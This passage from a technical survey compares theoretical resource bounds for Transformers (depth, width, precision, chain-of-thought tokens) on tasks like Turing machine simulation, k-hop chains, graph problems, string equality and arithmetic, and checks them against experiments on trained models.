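Triangle counting has an intermediate solution with depth O(log log N) and width N^ε. It needs blank tokens, and their number depends on how many forests (graphs without cycles) it takes to cover all the edges. In the worst case for 1,000 vertices, when every pair is joined, covering the edges takes 500 forests, and the solution needs up to about 250 million blank tokens, ignoring constants. The constant-depth construction needs no blank tokens, but its width is on the order of 100,000.

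### Simulating a Turing machine

Many constructions simulate a Turing machine with chain of thought, so comparing them shows what resources each one uses for the same task. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares several, including those by Pérez and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), Li and Wang (2026), and Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2026).

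In the table, t is the number of steps the machine takes on a given input. T is the largest number of steps, and S the largest amount of tape, that the model must handle. All entries are growth rates.

| Construction | Depth | Width | Precision | Generated tokens | Parameters | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pérez and colleagues | constant | constant | log T | t | constant | hard |
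| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | log T | t | constant | hard |
| Li and colleagues | constant | log T | constant | t log t | T (log T)² | softmax |
| Li and Wang | constant | constant | constant | t S^ε | constant | hard |
| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | T | exponential in t | constant | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log T | log T | log log T | t | (log T)³ | softmax |
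| The same, with summaries | log S | log S | log log S | t | (log S)³ | softmax |

Li and colleagues keep depth and precision constant by storing an entire circuit in the position vectors. For T = 1,048,576, T(log₂ T)² is about 419 million, while (log₂ T)³ is 8,000. Their softmax also relies on rounding small attention weights to zero, so a given model can fail if its precision is too high.

Jiang and colleagues use softmax and the same weights for every input length. Their model simulates a machine that stores its data in counters, which can take exponentially more steps than a Turing machine. The precision must be high enough for the resulting context length, so it grows in proportion to T.

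Li and Wang's construction has constant depth, width and precision. The table doesn't show that it also needs unusual position encodings that depend on S, or that S determines its context length even when a particular run uses little tape.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction looks cheap too, but it is very sensitive to rounding. It represents tape position i by the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic, each position matches itself best. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with seven stored mantissa bits, the vectors for positions 6 and 7 become

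(0.6992, 0.1162, −0.6992, −0.1162) and (0.6992, 0.1001, −0.6992, −0.1001)

The first coordinates are now equal. The inner product of position 7 with itself is 0.998, but with position 6 it is 1.001, so the head reads the wrong cell. Brösamle and Eckstein found that the same error first occurs at position 61 in 32-bit arithmetic and at position 7,875 in 64-bit arithmetic. The theorem allows precision to grow as a constant times log T, so these failures are consistent with it, but they show that the constant can be large.

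### Using only −1, 0 and 1

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid fine distinctions between numbers by spreading the information over more coordinates and layers. They first build a hard-attention model whose token vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, with positions written in binary.

Each generated token records the machine's new state, the symbols it writes and how its tape heads move in one step. To produce the next token, the model must compute where the tape heads are and what symbols they read. Earlier constructions find a tape head by averaging all its moves so far, which takes order log T bits. Here the model instead writes the tape heads' positions in binary after every r steps, where r is the number of bits in an address. It reads the latest written position and adds the moves since then, one layer at a time. A binary search over order r layers then finds the last token that wrote to that cell.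 Because r is of order log T, the depth is also of order log T.

Before division by √m, the attention scores are whole numbers, so different scores are at least 1 apart at any context length T. If both Q and K are multiplied by c, the gap after division is at least c²/√m. Softmax needs a gap of order log T, and m is also of order log T, so c only has to grow like (log T)^(3/4).

Softmax and rounding still leave small errors in the token vectors. An extra MLP after each attention layer removes them by moving any value within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. The MLP can be narrow because each coordinate has only three possible values. If a coordinate could take N different values, the MLP's width would have to grow in proportion to N. These corrections double the number of layers.

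The doubly logarithmic precision in the table applies only to the exponents of the attention weights. When a head divides its attention equally among N tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/N. For N = 1,048,576, that weight is 2^(−20), and storing 20 in an exponent takes five bits. The mantissas need only a constant number of bits, and the exponents of the activations grow even more slowly than those of the attention weights.

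With summaries, the model occasionally writes down the machine's state and tape, then continues with only that summary in its context. The model's size then depends on how much tape the machine uses rather than how long it runs. Summarising too often adds many tokens, while summarising too rarely makes the context long. The construction makes each stretch of simulated steps about as long as the summary before it, which keeps the total number of tokens proportional to t.

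### Why theorists should report every resource

Two of the results above seem to disagree about width, mostly because the graph result doesn't count depth inside the MLP. With padding, making a constant-depth model wider adds nothing once it has order log N bits of precision. On graphs, linear width reduces the depth for the cycle problem from order log n, if the conjecture holds, to two layers. A constant-depth Transformer with ordinary MLPs stays in TC0 however wide it is, and the cycle problem is outside TC0 unless TC0 contains every problem solvable in logarithmic memory. If TC0 doesn't contain all those problems, the polynomial-size MLP in the two-layer construction must become deeper as the graph grows, which moves the depth from the attention layers into the MLP.

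A complete statement of the resources used would give the depth, heads, embedding dimension, model width, MLP width, precision, weight size and number of extra tokens as functions of N. It would also specify when the network rounds its sums and how the weights depend on the input length. Constants also matter for applying the result to a model of a particular size.

Brösamle and Eckstein calculate the limits that different resources set for a model the size of GPT-3. In bfloat16, precision would allow contexts of about 8.5 × 10³⁷ tokens. Heads with 128 coordinates have room for 32-bit addresses, enough for 4.3 billion tokens. But with the error-correcting MLPs, 96 layers can handle only 16-bit addresses, or 65,536 tokens, which guarantees a simulation of around 8,000 steps. Considering only precision would therefore overestimate the possible context length by a factor of about 10³³. The MLP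 also needs one hidden unit for each possible transition of the simulated machine, so GPT-3's MLP width of 49,152 can barely accommodate a machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states.

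## Do the measures predict what trained models can do?

The limits that Brösamle and Eckstein calculate for a model of GPT-3's size concern weights chosen by hand. The practical importance of lower bounds depends on whether the inputs they rule out fit into a real model's context. Experiments can then show whether trained models succeed and fail where the theorems predict.

### GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

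The bound for composing two functions is the easiest to evaluate because all its constants are specified. With n entries in each function, it applies when H(m + 1)p is less than n log₂ n. The table compares GPT-3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with downloadable weights that was released on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dimensions come from the reference page *deepseek v4 pro*, and its million-token context is described in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. The values for both models are calculated assuming 16-bit numbers.

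| | GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context length N | 2,048 | about 1,000,000 |
| Layers L | 96 | 61 |
| Heads H | 96 | 128 |
| Embedding dimension m | 128 | 512 |
| H(m + 1)p | 198,144 bits | 1,050,624 bits |
| Smallest n to which the bound applies | 14,350 | about 65,650 |
| Hmp per token of context | 96 bits | 1 bit |
| log₂ N | 11 | 20 |

The bound is irrelevant to GPT-3. The prompt must list both functions, so even at one token per entry, the smallest case the bound rules out takes 28,700 tokens, or 14 times GPT-3's context. At a realistic five tokens per entry, a full context holds about 200 entries of each function, and describing one such function takes less than 1% of the bits a layer can deliver. In principle, one layer could deliver the whole input to a single token, since it has room for 96 bits per token of context and identifying one of 65,536 tokens takes only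 16.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a context almost 500 times as long, but a layer can deliver only about five times as many bits. Two functions with 65,650 entries each fit into a million tokens if each entry takes at most 7.6 tokens. At five tokens per entry, each function can have 100,000 entries, and a single layer would then answer at least 12% of random queries incorrectly. With 8-bit numbers, the bound applies from about 34,800 entries.

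These figures are approximate because the formula assumes ordinary softmax attention over all the tokens. According to *DeepSeek V4* (2026), the model compresses its keys and values by a factor of 4 in some layers and 128 in others, and some layers attend to only 1,024 selected entries. The bound also covers only one of the model's 61 layers, and two ordinary layers are enough to compose functions. The bound therefore shows that the model must use more than one layer for this task, not that the model will fail.

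Peng and colleagues give examples of language models failing to compose functions with far fewer entries than this. They call this evidence anecdotal. Their theorem can't explain those failures because the functions were too small for it to apply and the models had many layers.

### Log N and the number of layers

GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both have more than log₂ N layers, but some constructions need more than they have. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages takes 4⌈log₂ N⌉ + 5 layers. GPT-3's 96 layers are enough for about four million tokens, far more than its context length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers are enough for only 16,384 tokens, and a million tokens would take 85. No theorem shows that 85 layers are necessary, so a better construction might need only 61. Following a chain of look-ups takes far less depth. With 61 layers, the doubling construction could follow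 2⁵⁹ hops.

Counting every layer can also be misleading. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes several recent open-weight models that use full attention, in which any token can attend to any earlier one, in only some of their layers. In Qwen 3.6 27B, three out of four layers are instead a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. In another model, the remaining layers let each token attend only to a window of 1,024 tokens. A 60-layer model with Qwen's pattern would have 15 full-attention layers, fewer than log₂ N, which is about 18 for a context of 256,000 tokens. The other layers also process information, but Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent networks, and attention limited to small windows and a few global tokens, cannot use the doubling shortcut efficiently.

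### Depth in trained k-hop models

The clearest agreement between theory and training comes from the k-hop task. Sanford and colleagues trained Transformers with two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters. Each input had 100 symbols from an alphabet of four, and each model had to handle every k from 0 to 16. They tested each model on 100 inputs per k.

The four-layer models did well up to k = 4, the five-layer models up to k = 8 and the six-layer models up to k = 16. Each extra layer doubled the number of hops the models could handle, as in the doubling construction. These results fit a threshold of ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers better than Sanford and colleagues' own formula, which rounds the logarithm down. The trained models' attention patterns also closely matched the pointers in the construction, and the threshold still grew logarithmically with k in wider models.

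The lower bound on depth doesn't explain why the shallower models failed, because it applies only when the width is much smaller than k. Here k was at most 16, and the models must have been roughly 80 to 460 coordinates wide, since a standard layer of width D has about 12D² weights. The whole input contains only 200 bits, which fit into 13 numbers of 16 bits, so a shallow model could in principle have gathered the input into one token and left the rest to a sufficiently large MLP. Either the MLPs in these models were too small for this or training did not find the weights. The experiment shows that training can find the efficient construction, and that it did not find a substitute in models with fewer layers.

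### Graph tasks in order of difficulty

The later study by Sanford and colleagues sorts graph tasks by the size of Transformer needed to solve them. One small layer is enough for retrieval tasks, such as counting vertices, while the other tasks require more depth. To test whether trained models follow this order, the researchers trained a 60-million-parameter Transformer from scratch on GraphQA, a set of questions about small random graphs. They also fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 examples per task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

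| Task | Known construction | 60M, 1,000 examples | 60M, 100,000 examples | 11B, 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count vertices | one layer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Count edges | one layer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Check whether an edge exists | one layer | 67.6 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| Find a vertex's degree | one layer | 31.5 | 91.7 | 68.8 |
| Check connectivity | log depth | 92.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
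| Check for cycles | log depth | 97.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Find the shortest path's length | log depth, large width | 57.4 | 97.2 | 92.8 |
| Count triangles | log log depth, blank tokens | 33.4 | 40.5 | 26.0 |

The results don't follow the theoretical order of difficulty. With 1,000 examples, the small model did much worse at finding a vertex's degree, which takes one layer, than at checking connectivity, which no small one-layer model can do. Part of the difference is that connectivity is easier to guess. It is a yes-or-no question, and one simple graph neural network scored 83.8% on it with either amount of training data. This suggests that most of the graphs have the same answer, so a score of 92.9% may not be far above guessing. A vertex's degree is harder to guess because it has many possible values.

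The amount of training data seems to have mattered more than the size of the model in Sanford and colleagues' experiment on shortest paths. In their table, the small model reaches 97.2% after 100,000 examples, more than the 92.8% of a model almost 200 times its size. This conflicts with their statement that only the pre-trained model came close to perfect, which they take as support for the idea that the task needs a very large model.

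The results for vertex degrees show most clearly that a task can be easy to express but hard to learn. A graph neural network that passes messages along edges reached 99.4% with 1,000 examples, while the small Transformer reached 31.5%. The graph network can only combine information from neighbouring vertices, which is what the task requires. A Transformer can do the same, but it first has to learn which tokens matter. General-purpose language models, prompted without training on the task, counted the vertices correctly at most 27.6% of the time in these tests, though one small Transformer layer can express that task too.

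High scores on GraphQA don't show that a model can solve the hard cases in the theorems either. For example, the cycles in GraphQA's graphs are very short, unlike those in the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture.

### Depth against width at a fixed size

To compare depth and width, Yehudai and colleagues trained five models with about 100,000 parameters each. The models had 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 layers and widths of 125, 89, 63, 45 and 40, respectively. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so doubling the depth at a fixed parameter count reduces the width by a factor of about √2.

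All five models reached similar accuracy at deciding whether graphs with 100 vertices were connected, and their training losses fell at similar rates. The shallow models took much less time to train and run, probably because a graphics processor can compute the coordinates of one layer in parallel but has to compute the layers one after another. The results were similar for graphs with 50 vertices and for counting triangles and cycles of length four.

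These results are consistent with the theorem that a constant number of layers is enough once the width is slightly more than linear in the number of vertices. But they do not test the matching limit, the conjecture that a model needs either linear width or logarithmic depth, because no combination of depth and width failed. The model with four layers and a width of 63 did as well as the others, even though its width is less than the graph's 100 vertices and its depth is less than log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6. The conjectured limit therefore isn't visible at this size.

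In a second experiment, Yehudai and colleagues trained one-layer models with two heads to count cycles of length four in graphs with 50 to 400 vertices, using widths from 100 to 800. The width at which the model could no longer fit its training data grew roughly in proportion to the number of vertices, n. Their construction for patterns with four vertices has a width of order n^1.75, which would grow 38-fold over this range, compared with eightfold for proportional growth. The two results are compatible because the construction gives only a sufficient width and covers every possible graph. The measurement is also coarse because the widths they tried were 100 apart.

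### Removing bits from a string comparison

Chakrabarti and colleagues proved in their equality theorem that losing one bit of precision can make it impossible to compare two strings. To see whether something similar happens after training, they trained one-layer models with two heads and an embedding dimension of 4 to compare strings of 15 to 100 bits. All the models were at least 99.6% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Chakrabarti and colleagues then converted them to fixed-point formats with fewer bits.

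The communication argument implies that a layer can't compare all strings of a given length if H(m + 1)p is smaller than that length. With two heads and m = 4, this quantity is 10p. The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs, with an asterisk where the bound rules out perfect accuracy.

| String length | 12 bits (10p = 120) | 8 bits (80) | 6 bits (60) | 4 bits (40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
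| 100 | 95.0% | 94.2%* | 71.2%* | 58.7%* |
| 50 | 97.4% | 99.5% | 88.5% | 74.2%* |
| 30 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 64.6% |
| 15 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.5% | 72.4% |

Chakrabarti and colleagues consider these results consistent with their theory, but they fit it only loosely. For strings of 100 bits, reducing precision from 12 to 8 bits takes the layer below the bound, yet it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With four bits of precision, the models were less accurate on strings of 15 bits, where the bound allows a perfect solution, than on strings of 50 bits, where it doesn't. Accuracy depended much more on the number of bits of precision than on whether the layer was above or below the bound. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to about 20 percentage points.

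A model can be accurate below the bound because the theorem applies only to models that get every pair of strings right. Suppose half the test pairs are equal and the rest are chosen at random. A model that compares only the first four bits of each string mistakes about one unequal pair in 16 for an equal one, so it is right about 97% of the time, whatever the length of the strings. The poor results with four bits of precision at length 15 must therefore have another cause, such as rounding that damages weights learned at higher precision. Training the models further with rounding switched on raised that score only from 72.4% to 78.3%.

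### Does arithmetic need 32 bits?

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that Transformers with constant depth and constant precision need more than polynomial width to multiply long numbers or to add up many of them. Both tasks contain majority, which AC0 circuits can't compute. With O(log N) bits of precision, constant width is enough for sums, and width of order n² is enough for products of n-digit numbers.

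Feng and colleagues then trained models with three and five layers on 51.2 million examples per task, using either 32-bit numbers or the 16-bit format bfloat16. In both formats, the models added two numbers of up to 32 digits with over 94% accuracy. When the models had to add three binary numbers, the bfloat16 versions got much worse between 7 and 10 digits, while the 32-bit versions stayed close to perfect. In multiplication, the accuracy of the bfloat16 models dropped sharply at 13 binary digits. Feng and colleagues also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Converting it from bfloat16 to a 4-bit format reduced its accuracy at adding three long decimal numbers by nearly 20%.

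Precision clearly mattered in these experiments, but the theorem about adding many numbers doesn't explain the result for three, because its proof requires the number of addends to grow. Adding three numbers takes only two ordinary additions, and Feng and colleagues proved that constant precision is enough for an ordinary addition. Rounding may be a simpler explanation. Bfloat16 represents every whole number exactly only up to 256, and three seven-digit binary numbers can add up to 381. A model that keeps the total in one coordinate would therefore start to make rounding errors at about the length where accuracy began to fall. The number format may also have affected how well the models trained.

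Brösamle and Eckstein found almost no benefit from 32-bit activations in a very different task. They trained Transformers to imitate a Sudoku search algorithm by writing out every step as a chain of thought. The models had a width of 512 and eight heads, and were trained on 20 billion tokens each. The six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens failed on many long solutions, even ones well below that length. Switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations left its accuracy curve practically unchanged, and longer training helped only partly. With eight layers, the model did well over the whole range of lengths.

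The result is limited evidence for Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, which increases depth and width with the context length, while earlier ones increase precision. Adding two layers also adds a third more layer weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of having more weights. The construction also doesn't predict the figure of eight layers. In it, even GPT-3's 96 layers are enough for only 65,536 tokens, but the Sudoku model handled a quarter of that with far fewer layers. The model only had to run one algorithm, whereas the construction works for any Turing machine.

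The two studies are compatible. A Sudoku search mostly looks up and copies symbols, which takes little precision if the attention scores are far enough apart. A model can do arithmetic digit by digit in the same way, but a small model may instead learn to add up quantities in a single coordinate, which takes many more bits.

Summaries made a larger difference than depth or precision. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer model to replace its context with a summary at regular intervals, using puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens to solve without summaries. The model solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each took between one and nine million tokens.

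### How long an output can a prompt produce?

Most of these theorems predict only how a requirement grows. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, give a number for a particular model. Suppose a prompt consists of k vectors with D coordinates each, and each coordinate ranges from −r to r in steps of ε. If the model always writes its most likely next token, each prompt produces only one output. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ outputs of length n, so some prompt can produce every one of them only if

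n ≤ k · D log₂(1 + 2r/ε) / log₂ V

The logarithm in the numerator is the number of bits per coordinate, so multiplying it by D gives the number of bits in the prompt. The formula divides this by the number of bits needed to name each output token. For a model with D = 1,024, eight bits per coordinate and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the limit is 512 output tokens per prompt vector. For every token beyond that limit, the share of possible outputs that some prompt can produce falls by another factor of at least 65,536.

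Meyer and colleagues tested the formula with a method called cramming. They kept a trained model's weights fixed and adjusted between one and five prompt vectors until the model produced a chosen text exactly, or until the search failed. The targets were passages from books and strings of random tokens, with 20 for each combination of lengths. The success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then fell steeply. The length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of prompt vectors.

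Meyer and colleagues found that the formula overestimated that length by a factor of 7.8 to 20.4 in the seven models they compared. Some of the excess arises because real token vectors fill only part of the available space, and because some tokens are much easier to produce than others. Correcting for both reduced the factor to between 4.6 and 10.8.

This is a good result for a formula that uses almost nothing about the model except its token vectors. However, the comparison uses book passages, which are easier to compress than the typical sequences in the counting argument, since most sequences are random. The models could produce only shorter random strings from the same number of vectors, so the formula's overestimate must be larger for random strings. The search might also have missed some prompts that work, which would make the models look more limited than they are.

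Cramming uses prompt vectors that no text could produce. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^k prompts of k ordinary tokens. A model that always picks the most likely token gives only one output per prompt, so it can't produce most sequences longer than the prompt, whatever its architecture.

Meyer and colleagues also argue that every Transformer has a maximum output length beyond which it cannot produce most sequences, however long the prompt. Their argument makes the extra assumption that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors occur in nearly the same proportions. They illustrate the claim with models that learned to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then failed abruptly on longer ones. But the maximum in their theorem grows exponentially with D, so for a real model it is vastly longer than the strings in the experiment. The copying failures look more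 like poor generalisation beyond the training lengths than a limit on what the model can express.

### Constants and training

Peng and colleagues criticise earlier limits, such as Hahn's for parity, because those limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs. The same objection applies to their own bound at GPT-3's size, but much less to one layer of a model with a million-token context. The objection remains strong for bounds with unspecified constants. The experiments on k-hop chains, graphs and Sudoku do not show how long an input must be before the conditional depth bounds apply. The equality and cramming experiments come closer to answering the objection, because their bounds give definite numbers at the sizes tested. The cramming formula predicted the shape of the curve correctly but was too high by a moderate factor. The equality bound did not match the point where accuracy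 fell.

The other objection is that training may not find the weights that a theorem proves exist. This objection doesn't apply to a given task and model size if a trained model of that size succeeds across the tested inputs, as the six-layer k-hop models and the eight-layer Sudoku model did. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may be too small or training may have gone wrong. Degree counting and parity show how large the effect of training problems can be. A two-layer Transformer can compute parity, but Chiang and Cholak could not train one to learn it.

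Brösamle and Eckstein wrote a program that converts a Turing machine into the weights of a working Transformer, and they checked the results on random machines. This confirms that the construction works, but it doesn't test whether training can find such weights. They also point out that regular languages remain hard to learn, although their theorem covers these languages.

No experiment can establish a lower bound in the same way, because there are always more weights to try. Repeated failures are more convincing when several training methods, more data and longer training all fail at the same size, and a slightly larger model succeeds under the same conditions. The k-hop experiment comes closest to this, with a threshold that moved by one layer each time k doubled. The Sudoku experiment compares only two depths, and their results clearly differ at only one length.
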